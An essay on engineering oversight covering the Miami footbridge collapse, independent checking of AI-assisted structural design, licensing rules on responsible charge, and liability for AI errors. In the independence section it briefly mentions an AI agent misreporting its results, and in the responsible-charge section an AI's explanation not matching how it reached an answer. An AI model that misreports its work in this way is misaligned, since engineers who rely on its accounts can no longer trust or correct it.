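The bridge at Florida International University in Miami was a concrete truss, with a deck below, a canopy above and a single row of sloping and vertical members between them. Builders made its 53 m main span beside the road and moved it into place on 10 March 2018. Five days later it fell onto the traffic below, killing one worker and five people in vehicles. The fullest account is *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

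The failure began at the north end, where a sloping member, number 11, and a vertical one, number 12, met the deck. Member 11 pushed down and outwards at about 32 degrees to the deck. The outward part of the push tended to slide the members off the deck, and the downward part clamped the joint together. The workers had cast the members onto concrete that had already hardened, so the joint relied on friction and on the steel bars crossing it. With the factors that the designers, FIGG Bridge Engineers, used, its strength was

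0.9 × (steel area × steel strength + permanent clamping force)

FIGG made errors on both sides of the comparison. It had four computer models of the bridge at different stages, and one gave a sliding force of about 8,900 kN at this joint. FIGG used two others, which gave less than 4,450 kN, to design the joint. After the collapse, the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) calculated a force of about 8,100 kN for the bridge as it stood that day, so the design figure was 46% too low. The NTSB could not determine why FIGG had ignored the higher result.

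The error in strength came from a safety factor. Designers multiply the weight of a bridge by 1.25 to avoid underestimating the load. But at this joint, weight also increases the clamping force, so a cautious designer would multiply it by 0.9 when calculating the strength. FIGG used 1.25 there too, and counted the weight of pedestrians who might not be on the bridge, which made the calculated strength about 20% too high. Together, the two errors made the joint look more than twice as strong, relative to its load, as it was. It had 31 cm² of steel across it and needed about 84 cm² more.

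### A peer review that left out the joints

Florida's rules required an independent firm to verify the design with different programs and processes. FIGG first planned to use another of its own offices, but the state objected. FIGG then asked outside firms for bids. Louis Berger offered a thorough review with independent models for $110,000, while two competitors bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger then cut its price to $61,000 and its time from ten weeks to seven, without changing the agreed scope.

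Louis Berger's engineer built a separate model of the finished bridge in a different program, but did not analyse the construction stages or the joints. He told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that FIGG had not agreed to the time and money. Louis Berger nevertheless sealed letters certifying that it had verified the plans and that they met the state's requirements.

The reviewer probably had most of what he needed to find the error. FIGG's own model of the finished bridge gave the higher sliding force, and Louis Berger's model calculated the forces in the members. If Louis Berger's force in member 11 was similar to the one in FIGG's model, multiplying it by the cosine of 32 degrees would have given roughly twice the sliding force that FIGG had used.

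Louis Berger also lacked the state qualification for complex concrete bridges. Florida had turned down its application in 2013 because its engineers had not shown enough experience. A data error later put the firm on the state's online list of qualified reviewers. FIGG did not ask for the official letter, and the state did not check its own records when the certificates arrived.

This regime was strict on paper. The bridge would have been in category 3 in Britain on three counts, because of its span, its post-tensioned concrete and its unusual design. The NTSB concluded that an explicit requirement to check every joint might have prevented the collapse. That seems right, though the rules already required independent confirmation of the design results, and a reviewer who had run out of time might not have fully met an explicit requirement either.

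### The response to the cracks

Damage appeared nearly three weeks before the bridge collapsed. On 24 February, while workers were removing the temporary supports, people heard a loud crack and found damage at the joint. The damage became much worse on 10 March, when workers released the tension in the steel rods inside member 11 as planned. Engineers often accept cracks up to about 0.4 mm wide in reinforced concrete, but some of these were more than 40 times as large.

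FIGG told the builder that the cracks were not a safety concern. At a meeting on the morning of 15 March, it proposed tightening the rods again to return the bridge to its earlier condition. The firm inspecting the construction, Bolton Perez, later said that people at the meeting had asked for a peer review of the repair plan first. FIGG did not consider the work a change to the design, and the work went ahead without a peer review.

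Because member 11 sloped, tightening the rods added 1.6 times as much outward force on the joint as clamping force. Even with the friction factor of 1.0 used in FIGG's calculation, each extra kilonewton of clamping could resist only one kilonewton of sliding force, so the repair made the joint more likely to slide. The bridge fell just after the workers had finished, while the road underneath was still open. Merrison's committee had recommended independent checks of construction methods 45 years earlier.

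### What independence means when both sides use AI

Louis Berger was a separate company with its own model, and Japan's inspection bodies were separate from Aneha, but their checks still missed the errors. Formal separation is therefore not enough, and a more useful test is whether a check is independent of a particular error, meaning that the checker could still get the right answer if the designer had made that error.

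Rerunning an AI agent's input file would reveal a falsified printout like Aneha's, or an agent that misreported its results. But it does not test the inputs. If the agent left the load off one beam, the load will still be missing when the checker reruns the file, even in a different solver.

If the designer and the checker use the same solver, the same error can appear in both sets of calculations. CROSS called for varied quality assurance after one error of this kind, a wrong steel section. Florida addresses this risk by requiring a different program for the check, while the British rules on independent models let the checker choose the program.

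If the designer and the checker use the same AI model, it may misread an ambiguous drawing in the same way for both, even if they work at different firms and ask it separately. Another company's model may well make the same error.

For AI-assisted work, an independent checker should start from the drawings and the agreed criteria, not from the designer's prompts, input files or summaries. The checker should personally decide the spans, supports and loads, and calculate the most important forces without using the designer's AI model or solver. The designer and checker should both record which models and programs they used, because otherwise nobody can tell which ones they had in common. The British ban on exchanging calculation sheets would also need to cover prompts and input files.

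The designer and the checker should still compare results, but only after the checker has reached their own answer. A Florida reviewer who had seen all four of FIGG's models might have noticed that one gave twice the force of the others. But seeing them before doing the check could have persuaded the reviewer to accept FIGG's choice.

### A second model or a cheaper check

The strongest case for a separately built model comes from the same investigation. Four FHWA engineers each modelled the Florida bridge in a different program. The sliding forces they calculated at the joint that failed ranged from 8,030 to 8,210 kN, a difference of about 2%. Such close agreement showed that a design value of less than 4,450 kN was plainly wrong. A full model also covers the whole structure, so it can reveal errors where nobody thought to look.

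The four models agreed less closely elsewhere. At the top of member 11, the highest calculated force was 20% above the lowest, and at one lightly loaded joint it was five times the lowest. A checker has to decide in advance how large a difference needs an explanation. Otherwise the checker can easily dismiss a real error as a difference between programs, much as the engineers at Hartford dismissed the sagging roof.

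A simpler method could also have exposed the load error in Florida. News reports put the weight of the span at 950 US tons, or about 8,450 kN, so each end carried about 4,225 kN. Assume that three-quarters of this came down member 11 and that the rest reached the pier more directly. At 32 degrees, the outward force is 1.6 times the downward force:

0.75 × 4,225 × 1.6 × 1.25 ≈ 6,300 kN

The last factor is the usual increase for safety. The estimate is below the FHWA's figure, mainly because it leaves out the force from the tensioned rods, but it is still over 40% above the force FIGG used. The estimate takes a few minutes and shares no software, input file or AI model with the design. But the checker has to choose the right joint, and the estimate would not have revealed the error in the joint's strength.

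Cost is the main objection to requiring a second model for everything. Experienced checkers are scarce, as Japan found in 2007, and a requirement that nobody has time to meet can produce certificates like Louis Berger's. The British categories are a reasonable compromise because they reserve the fullest checks for complex structures. Simple structures still need a hand check of the total load and the largest forces, because AI systems can make elementary mistakes on them too.

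AI may weaken the cost objection by making a second model much cheaper to build. An agent could produce one from the drawings in a fraction of the time an engineer needs, and a firm could afford it even for ordinary buildings. But if an AI system produced both models, both could misread the drawings in the same way. The time saved is useful only if the checker uses some of it to examine the supports, the loads and the joints.

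## Professional licences: what a seal certifies when AI did the work

In the United States, an engineer's seal on a design certifies that the engineer directed the work from the beginning, whereas an independent checker can start after the designers have finished. The seal does not guarantee that the result is correct, and an engineer who seals a calculation without having directed the work breaks the licensing rules even if every number is right. AI makes these rules easier to break, because an agent can deliver a complete calculation before the engineer has made any decision about the structure.

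### Responsible charge

In licensing, directing the work is called responsible charge. NCEES, the national council of US licensing boards, defines this in its model law as "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering work. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a voluntary body, tells engineers to check their own state's definition because the wording varies.

Under NSPE's position statement *Responsible Charge*, the engineer must be actively engaged from conception to completion, and must either make the engineering decisions personally or supervise and control the people who make them. Reviewing documents that someone else prepared, without having taken part in their development, is not enough.

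Even a careful review may miss a condition, because a finished calculation contains only the conditions its author thought of. A reviewer who receives a correct analysis of a full water tank may never ask about the empty one, while an engineer who was there at the start would have had to list the load cases.

### From drafting software to AI

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on cases about anonymous engineers, but it cannot take away a licence. For decades it has applied the same rule to new technology: NSPE's code of ethics forbids engineers to sign documents "not prepared under their direction and control".

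At first the board read those words strictly. Case 86-2 concerned the chief engineer of a large firm, who sealed plans he had no time to review in detail. The board concluded, as NSPE later recounted, that "direction" and "control" together suggested an engineer would have to perform every task in preparing the plans. The board relaxed this reading in Case 90-6. According to NSPE's *BER Case 20-02*, the board wanted to reflect actual practice and avoid an impossible standard, so it allowed engineers to seal plans they had not personally prepared as long as they checked them.

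In Case 90-6, the board accepted computer-aided drafting and design software but warned that engineers could come to rely on it too heavily or let it replace their judgment. In the same opinion, the board named AI as the next development.

In case 98-3, an engineer received an advertisement for a CD-ROM that would supposedly let anyone design and cost a construction project by pointing and clicking. According to the advertisement, a user who had never designed a highway could click on "Highways". The engineer bought it and began offering design and construction services with no experience of such work. The board found this unethical. A competent engineer may use software to work faster, but software cannot make up for a lack of competence.

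### Case 24-2

NSPE's board considered generative AI in case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An experienced environmental engineer had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and draw up plans to change the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The engineer was less confident as a writer, and the supervisor who used to review the engineer's drafts had retired. So the engineer used AI to draft both the report and the plans, although the drafting tool was new to the market and the engineer had never used it.

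The engineer checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases. The client found it satisfactory but said it seemed to have two authors. The engineer gave the plans only a cursory review and made a few adjustments for the site. The client found dimensions that did not line up, and the plans left out safety features that local regulations required.

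The board found the use of AI for the report partly ethical. The engineer was competent in the subject and had verified the text, so the report remained under the engineer's direction and control. But the engineer had uploaded the client's private information without permission and had not cited technical sources. The board found that the engineer had acted unethically on the plans by failing to maintain responsible charge before sealing them, though it did not object to the use of AI itself.

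The finding on the report is hard to reconcile with NSPE's position statement. The AI software drafted both documents from information the engineer supplied, and the main difference was how well the engineer checked them afterwards. If checking after preparation can never amount to responsible charge, the report should have failed too. The engineer had some involvement in the report's development, having observed the site for over a year and refined the prompts, but the opinion relies mostly on the review.

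The board's comparison of AI to an intern gives a better test. An engineer should set guidelines and constraints for the solution, challenge the result, and understand it before accepting it. The engineer in the case did not do this for the plans. Doing so would also have helped catch the missing safety features, which could not be found by checking only what was on the drawing. An engineer who had first listed the local regulations' requirements could have looked for each one.

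The opinion is also inconsistent about whether engineers must tell the client they used AI. In the discussion, the board writes that AI "fundamentally shaped" both documents, and that this warranted disclosure under the code's rule on giving credit for engineering work. In the conclusion, the board compares AI to other design software and finds no professional or ethical obligation to disclose its use unless the contract requires it. It then advises engineers to consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role.

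The comparison with other software works for a program that solves equations the engineer has set up. It works less well for a tool that produced the layout and specifications, because a client who knew this might have asked for a more thorough review. Disclosure need not be a burden. ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), a report for engineering firms, includes a two-sentence statement of what AI tools did and who takes responsibility for the conclusions.

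### Whether prompting and reviewing is enough

Suppose an engineer uses an AI agent to analyse the two-column frame from the earlier example, in which fixing the bases halves the moment. The engineer tells the agent that the column bases can turn freely, specifies the loads and the code of practice, and inspects the model before the agent runs it. The agent reports a moment of 125 kNm at the top of each column. The agent does nearly all the work, but this should count as responsible charge because the engineer made the decisions that determined the result and could have stopped or changed the work at any stage.

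Now suppose the engineer uploads the architect's drawings and asks for a finished design. The agent assumes fixed bases and reports 62.5 kNm. The engineer reads the output, finds it plausible and seals it. Under NSPE's wording, this is not responsible charge, and it would not have been even if the bases really were fixed. To take responsible charge, the engineer would have to revisit each important decision and make it personally, which amounts to directing the design a second time.

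Many real cases will fall between these two, and NSPE's wording does not settle them. If an AI agent is only a tool, the engineer must have personally made every engineering decision, which is unrealistic when an agent makes hundreds of choices in a row. If the agent is more like an assistant, the engineer can supervise its decisions. But a supervisor can ask a junior engineer why they assumed fixed bases and expect an honest account. An AI system's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. In *Regulation in the AI Era*, Raybon (2025), who directs Florida's engineering board, asks whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" what an algorithm produces. Raybon thinks the state's rules were not built for such tools.

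A workable approach is to separate engineering decisions from clerical ones, such as how the nodes are numbered. The engineer should make or expressly approve each engineering decision, including the supports, loads, materials, load cases and choice of method, before relying on the results.

ACEC's *NC PE Board Successor Engineer Guidance* describes a North Carolina rule that lets a "successor engineer" take over finished work when, for example, the original engineer is unavailable or was licensed in another state. The successor must still take responsible charge. This is a weak precedent for AI output, because in those examples another engineer had already directed the work. A finished design from an AI service is more like the alarm manufacturer's design in an earlier opinion discussed in NSPE's *BER Case 20-06*. An engineer did not have responsible charge of that design, because the manufacturer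 was an independent contractor and the engineer had taken no part in the initial design.

### Guidance from four regulators

Regulators agree that the engineer remains responsible for AI-assisted work but differ on what the engineer must do. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI as a tool that existing rules cover. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors is more demanding in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025).

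The Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors (2026) voted unanimously in January to adopt and distribute a statement by NCEES. The board's covering letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), says that the statement is not part of Idaho law or rules. The most detailed of the four is the *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) from PEGNL, the regulator in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador.

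| | Texas, November 2024 | North Carolina, July 2025 | Idaho, January 2026 | Newfoundland and Labrador, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Advisory opinion | Board guidelines | Guidance, not law or rule | Guideline; breaches could lead to discipline |
| Competence | Engineer must already be competent in the work | Same, and must understand the tool's limits | No AI use outside the engineer's competence; should understand the tool's limits | Must know the tool well enough to judge it, with training if necessary |
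| Checking | Review for completeness and accuracy | Must be able to reproduce the output without AI | Independent checks before use | Independent verification by traditional methods or professional judgment |
| AI records | None specified | Inputs, methods, tool assessments and checks | Methods, data sources and assumptions | Tool and version, its role, sources and checks |
| Telling clients | No stated duty | No stated duty | No stated duty | Required if AI materially influences the work |
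| Examples of uses ruled out | Relying on output without review | Using input data the engineer has not verified | Replacing professional judgment | AI-only seismic analysis; unverified drawings as final work; unqualified operators |

North Carolina's rule on reproducing the output is potentially the strictest. Running the same prompt again would not satisfy it, because that still depends on the AI program. For a frame, the engineer could build the model in an ordinary solver. For a shape selected from thousands using a surrogate model, the engineer could analyse that shape with finite elements, though not repeat the whole search. But the guidelines require only that the engineer be capable of reproducing the result, so an engineer who could do so but never does may meet this requirement and still seal a wrong answer.

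Newfoundland and Labrador's guideline has a similar gap, because it lets engineers verify AI output with "professional judgment" instead of a traditional calculation. The engineers at Hartford also relied on professional judgment when they dismissed the sagging roof. The guideline is otherwise more practical. It tells engineers to test a tool on problems with known answers and find out where it fails. It calls for more human review if they cannot inspect how the tool works, as with most language models. It also says that engineers cannot defend themselves in disciplinary proceedings by blaming software.

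Good records protect the engineer as well as the public. According to ethics training material from NCDOT (2026), North Carolina's transport department, engineers bear the burden of demonstrating responsible charge. An engineer who chose every support and load in conversation with an AI agent but kept no record could have trouble proving two years later that they made those choices.

### Newer rules and disciplinary cases

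NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2025) reported that the council had adopted the AI statement that Idaho later distributed. The statement urges licensing boards to develop their own specific guidelines or rules. The council itself has moved slowly since then. NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) contains 25 motions from the committees on law enforcement, licensure and model rules, none of which mentions AI. One motion would define a seal as representing that the professional is "in responsible control of the sealed document", which would apply to AI-assisted work without naming it.

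Other professional bodies have gone further. British Columbia's engineering regulator issued an advisory on AI in 2024, and Quebec's issued guidance in 2025. In Britain, the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors introduced a professional standard on AI for all its members, effective 9 March 2026, according to Sensors and Systems' *RICS releases first global standard for responsible use of AI in surveying* (2025).

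As of December 2026, no licensing board appears to have published an order disciplining an engineer for relying on AI. This is only weak evidence that engineers are using it well, because boards may settle complaints privately, and a board that disciplines an engineer for failing to maintain responsible charge might not mention how the engineer produced the drawings. Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, discusses complaints about AI use in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), without naming an actual case. She suggests that investigators ask whether AI was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly and supervised it, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility for the output.

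Boards can already act against false claims of responsible charge. After a hearing in January 2026, Oklahoma's licensing board found that a firm had offered or performed engineering services without a current licence. The firm had also told clients and permitting authorities that its plans were prepared under lawful responsible charge. An engineer who had left the firm in 2023 told the board that he had neither produced nor authorised them. The same allegation would fit a firm that put an absent engineer's name on an AI-produced design, although this case did not involve AI.

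### Work that needs no licence

Licensing rules do not cover all engineering calculations. Many US states exempt engineers who design their employer's products, so an engineer at a car manufacturer may use an AI-produced calculation that nobody seals. The public then relies on product regulation and the manufacturer's own tests for protection.

Idaho limits its definition of professional engineering to services offered to or performed for the public. But the board's *Professional Engineering Guidance Document* (2026) says that people who design a structure for themselves still need a licensed engineer if the work involves professional engineering.

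In Britain, anyone may offer structural design. CROSS has published a report about an unqualified designer who produced 40 pages of output. A calculation that long can look like the work of an expert, and a language model can now produce one in minutes for someone who understands none of it. The official who approves the building may then be the first person able to notice a mistake.

One of those officials told the Idaho board in 2006 that the office always asked for supporting calculations but was not qualified to review them. The official added that cover pages commonly listed the right design criteria while the calculations used different ones. The board's guidance tells officials who lack the expertise to seek help from someone who has it. It also allows unlicensed examiners to do calculations for verification, so they can legally compare the total load on the cover page with the loads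 in the calculation.

### Whether the rules should change

Texas's board considers AI one more tool and existing rules adequate. There are good arguments for this view. Responsible charge does not depend on the technology used, and the rule against sealing work one did not direct already forbids the worst uses of AI. Detailed rules about particular models would soon be out of date. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (2024) adds that AI cannot be held accountable, which is a reason to keep one identifiable person answerable for each design.

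But the existing rules give little guidance on how much checking is enough. A conscientious engineer and a careless one can both claim to have reviewed the output, and because of automation bias, even the conscientious one may have missed a serious error. Producing more designs also leaves less time to check each one. Suppose an engineer has 30 hours a week for directing and checking work. A single design gets all 30 hours, but if AI lets the firm produce ten a week, each gets three. The chief engineer in case 86-2 had the same difficulty with human staff, and AI could bring it to much smaller firms.

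Licensing boards could respond by requiring a minimum check. For each structure, the engineer would have to record who decided the supports and loads, and keep a short calculation of the main forces, done without the AI system. This would add little work for an engineer who already checks properly, and it would give an investigator specific records to ask for. It would be better than limiting how many designs one person may seal, since ten garden walls may need less attention than one footbridge, and firms could get around a limit by combining projects.

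Engineers could still treat such a record as a formality. The firm that reviewed the Florida footbridge certified a check it had not fully carried out, and another required document might not have stopped it. Random audits by the board would help, because an engineer who had to explain the recorded decisions in person could not easily bluff.

A more ambitious proposal is to license the people who build AI systems. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) argues that AI engineers should need a licence to build commercial products, follow technical and ethical standards set by their profession, and risk losing their livelihood if they fall below a minimum standard of care. She points to the hundreds of AI tools that developers built for hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, some within four weeks. Later studies found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested the tools, and concluded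 that none was ready for use on patients. NSPE takes a similar but narrower position. It holds that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety should meet the standards of professional engineering licensure.

Licensing could make developers more careful and give an engineer grounds to refuse to release an unsafe product. But the developer of a general-purpose language model cannot know whether a particular roof is tied to a particular wall. A licence for that developer would not prevent the most common modelling errors, and it might encourage users to trust the output too much, as hospitals trusted the maker of the Therac-25.

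The case is stronger for companies that sell AI-produced structural designs. Idaho already has a comparable rule for steel fabricators. If a fabricator designs the connections for a building, a licensed engineer must be in responsible charge of that design and seal it. The building's own engineer remains responsible for whether the overall design is adequate. Boards could apply the same rule to a company whose AI system designs the connections, without licensing everyone who trained the underlying model.

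### How junior engineers will gain judgment

All of these arrangements depend on engineers who can recognise a wrong answer. Junior engineers have traditionally learned to do this by doing calculations and building models, which a senior engineer then corrected. AI can now do much of that routine work. In the programming experiment described earlier, advanced programmers caught a much larger share of an AI agent's hidden errors than beginners did. The groups were small, and the result does not show how the advanced programmers acquired their skill. But it is a reason to worry that engineers who review AI output without first learning to do the work will miss more errors.

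AI may also help juniors learn faster. They could explore many more designs and see at once how a change in the supports alters the forces. This is most likely to help if they predict the effect before asking for the answer.

Under NCEES's model rules, an applicant's experience must show increasing quality and responsibility, and should be supervised by a licensed engineer. An NCEES motion for 2026 would change "supervision" to "supervision or mentorship", to help applicants whose employer has no licensed engineer to supervise them. The change is reasonable, but an outside mentor may find it harder to tell the applicant's work from an AI system's. Another motion would require applicants to identify someone familiar with their experience in each job, and boards could ask that person which work the applicant did.

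Elizabeth Beckett, the president of NCEES, has suggested in its newsletter that a licensing system designed today might supplement exams with portfolios, peer assessment and evidence of decisions in complex real conditions. A portfolio could include an AI-produced calculation that the applicant found to be wrong, with the applicant's own estimate and an explanation of the error. A firm could prepare junior engineers for this by having them estimate the main forces by hand before they see the AI system's results, and then explain any large difference to a senior engineer. This would take some of the time that AI saves, so firms that compete on price may not do it unless licensing boards start asking for the evidence.

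## Duty of care, software vendors and insurance

A licensing board can discipline an engineer who seals a bad design, but people injured by the design usually have to seek compensation by suing the engineer or the engineering firm for negligence. Software vendors have rarely had to pay, because their licences limit what they owe and courts have enforced those limits. A new European directive and several US bills would change this. Some insurers have started to exclude losses that involve AI.

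### How a negligence claim works

A claimant must show that the engineer owed them a duty, that the engineer's work fell below the standard of care, and that this breach caused their loss. In the earlier example, an AI agent leaves the load off one of 15 beams. Suppose the engineer reads through the output and seals the design, and the beam later collapses onto a tenant.

Engineers generally owe a duty of care to anyone whom a careless design could foreseeably injure, so the duty is easy to establish for an injured person. It is harder to establish for someone who has only lost money. Many US states have an economic loss rule, which limits negligence claims for losses that do not involve "something broken or someone bleeding", as the law firm Miller Nash's *Washington Supreme Court Announces the Death of Contracts* puts it. A contractor who loses money because of a wrong drawing may therefore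 have to rely on its contracts. According to Mondaq, the Texas Supreme Court reasoned in 2014 that liability for purely financial losses could become disproportionate, and that businesses can divide such risks by contract.

Courts usually rely on engineers testifying as expert witnesses to establish what a competent engineer would have done. Published guidance can also influence courts, so professional bodies word it carefully. ACEC, which represents US engineering firms, suggests in its *Guidelines on the Use of AI by Design Professional Firms* (2024) that the person in responsible charge review AI output, and that firms keep the output small enough for employees to understand. But it also says that these suggestions are not a standard of care and that firms may ignore them. A lawyer could otherwise present each suggestion as a requirement.

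The tenant's expert would probably point to a simple check. Each beam is 6 m long and carries 10 kN/m, so the upward forces at its two ends must add up to 60 kN, however stiff the columns are. For the beam with the missing load, the program's forces would add up to zero. A competent engineer would arguably have made this check for at least the main beams. An engineer who made sensible checks but missed a more obscure error might not be negligent.

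The tenant must also show that careful work would have prevented the injury. If someone had stored so much on the floor that even a correctly designed beam would have failed, the load missing from the calculation did not cause the collapse. An engineer who skipped a check might argue that it would not have found the error. The designers of Sleipner A could have argued that even the correct shear force would have passed the code's strength formula. But blaming the AI system is unlikely to help the engineer, because the review is meant to catch its mistakes.

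### When common practice is careless

If most firms only read through AI output before sealing it, an engineer who did the same could claim to have followed normal practice. This is usually a good defence, but courts have sometimes found that a whole industry was careless. The best-known US example is the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, about two tugs that lost their coal barges in a gale. The tugs had no working radios, so they missed the warnings that had sent other tugs to shelter. Few owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a "whole calling" could be too slow to adopt new devices.

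Courts usually give professions more freedom to set their own standards than they give tug owners. But in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's Supreme Court found two eye doctors negligent because they had not tested a young patient for glaucoma. Doctors did not routinely test people under 40, but the test was cheap and harmless.

Hand later expressed the idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

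B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of a loss that it would prevent, and L is the size of that loss. Suppose a hand check costs $400 of an engineer's time and a serious failure costs $5 million. The check is then worth doing if it prevents a failure in more than one design out of 12,500. Nobody knows the true rate for AI-produced designs, but the threshold is low enough that an engineer would struggle to justify skipping the check.

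The same reasoning could one day make it negligent not to use AI. Suppose an AI reviewer costs $20 per design and prevents one $5 million failure in every 20,000 designs, an average saving of $250 per design. If it also raises one false alarm per design, which takes $100 of an engineer's time to check, the total cost is $120 and the tool is worth using. With five false alarms per design, the cost rises to $520, which is more than the tool saves. A court would need to know how many errors the tool catches and how many it falsely reports, and most of the evidence so far comes from benchmarks.

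Engineers seem more likely to face an early legal duty to use a tool that compares the loads in a model with those in the written brief than to use a general AI reviewer, because the comparison tool is cheap and easy to test. HPAC Engineering's *ACEC Research* (2026), an article about the study by ACEC's research institute, already tells firms to weigh the risks of adopting AI against the risks of inaction. This is business advice, though, and no court appears to have found an engineer negligent for working without AI.

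### Why vendors have rarely paid

In July 1993 the construction company M.A. Mortenson ordered eight copies of Timberline Software's program for preparing bids. That December it used the program to prepare a bid for work at a Seattle hospital. According to the Supreme Court of Washington's opinion in *MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (2000), the program displayed the message "Abort: Cannot find alternate" 19 times that day. Mortenson submitted the bid anyway and won the job, then found that its price was about $1.95 million too low.

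Timberline had known about a bug since at least May, seven weeks before Mortenson's order. According to an internal memo, the bug appeared only under four unusual conditions and did not seem to be a major problem. Timberline sent a newer version of the software to some of the customers who had encountered the bug. Its lead programmer later accepted that the steps in the memo could reproduce Mortenson's error message.

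Timberline's licence limited its liability to the price of the licence. The terms were on the disk pouches and inside the manuals, but Mortenson said it had never seen them. The court ruled that Mortenson had accepted them by using the software, whether or not it had read them. It did not find the cap shockingly unfair, since Mortenson was a nationwide contractor that had bought licensed software before. Justice Sanders dissented, arguing that the parties had already made their contract when Timberline's dealer signed the purchase order, so Timberline could not add the cap later. The court decided the case on the contract and never ruled on whether Mortenson had been careless to ignore the 19 messages.

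In another case that year, Hou-Tex, a Texas oil company, drilled a dry well about 400 m from the intended spot because of a bug in SeisVision, a program for interpreting geological surveys. Hou-Tex's contractor, Saguaro, had used the program to choose the site, and it miscalculated data from plots with irregular boundaries. According to the Texas Fourteenth Court of Appeals' opinion in *Hou-Tex, Inc. v. Landmark Graphics* (2000), the vendor had known about the bug for about five months before drilling began. It had sent a corrected version to some customers, but not to Saguaro.

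Hou-Tex also lost. The economic loss rule barred its negligence claim because nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. The vendor had supplied the program "as is", and the court applied this disclaimer to Hou-Tex even though Hou-Tex had never agreed to it. Saguaro's contract with Hou-Tex also disclaimed liability, so Hou-Tex bore the loss from a bug it could not have known about.

The economic loss rule can bar a claim even when faulty software causes physical damage. In 2015 a bug in Emerson's control software cut off the oil to a power company's turbine, and Claims Journal's *Economic Loss Rule Bars Insurer Recovery for Utility's Damaged Turbine* (2020) puts the repairs at about $8.35 million. Another company had built the turbine years earlier, so the power company and its insurers argued that the turbine was separate property. The Fifth Circuit (2020), a federal appeals court, upheld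 the dismissal of their negligence and product liability claims. They could not recover under the contract either because, according to the Fifth Circuit's opinion, the trial court had found that it only required Emerson to fix the software.

Courts do not always enforce these limits. BIAW's *Worried about new court decision's impact on liability limits?* (2023), an alert from a builders' association, reports that Washington's Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down a builder's one-year limit on claims. But that contract was for building a home, and a survey by the law firm Watt Tieder still cites Mortenson's case to show that Washington's courts generally let businesses divide risks as they choose.

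A tenant injured by a falling beam has not accepted any licence and has suffered physical harm, so neither of the vendor's main defences applies in the same way. The vendor can still argue that the engineer had a duty to verify the result, as software manuals commonly state. If the engineer's firm pays the tenant $4 million and then seeks some of it from the vendor, a licence like Timberline's would limit the firm's recovery to the price of the software.

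### The European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim from vendors. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the vendor was careless. If the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one that the claimant has shown to be likely. Vendors cannot use a licence to avoid liability to the injured person, and they cannot pay that person less because someone else, such as an engineer, was also at fault.

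The directive protects individuals, so neither Mortenson nor Hou-Tex could have used it. It covers injury and damage to private property, but not purely financial losses or property used only for business, so an engineering firm could not use it to recover the cost of a redesign.

It is also unclear when a wrong calculation makes software defective. The directive's introductory text says that information is not a product, and a language model's answer looks more like information than a solver's faulty code does. A vendor that warned users to check every answer could also cite that warning in its defence. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reaches the market, and a weak building can stand for longer than that before it fails.

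### Competing proposals in the United States

US lawmakers have proposed very different rules, none of which is law. Three members of Congress released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, that the act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

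That description clearly fits an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers, a danger one of the bill's sponsors raised in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). It fits a wrong bending moment less well, because an engineer's decision to seal the design comes between the model and the injured person. The same doubt applies to the CLAIM Act, another draft bill, which would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

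The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in 2025, would affect engineers more directly. It would make developers strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects, count financial injury as harm, and make contract terms that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable. Its definition of AI includes software that uses "algorithmic or computational methods" to support decisions, so it might cover an ordinary finite element program. However, the bill lets individuals and government lawyers sue but does not mention companies, so a firm like Mortenson might still have no claim of its own.

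Senator Lummis's RISE Act, a U.S. Senate bill also from 2025, takes the opposite approach. A developer would be immune from liability for AI errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish the model's specification and a document describing its tests and limitations. Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) names engineers among these professionals and says they must verify the output and stand behind their advice. Published test results would help an engineer choose a tool, but they would not show which beam's load was missing from a particular calculation.

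### AI exclusions in insurance policies

Engineering firms usually have professional liability insurance, which covers negligent engineering, and general liability insurance, which covers accidents such as a visitor tripping in the office. The AI exclusions that attracted the most attention in 2026 apply to general liability. Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced them in January as optional additions. The broadest removes cover for injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, such as text, images or code.

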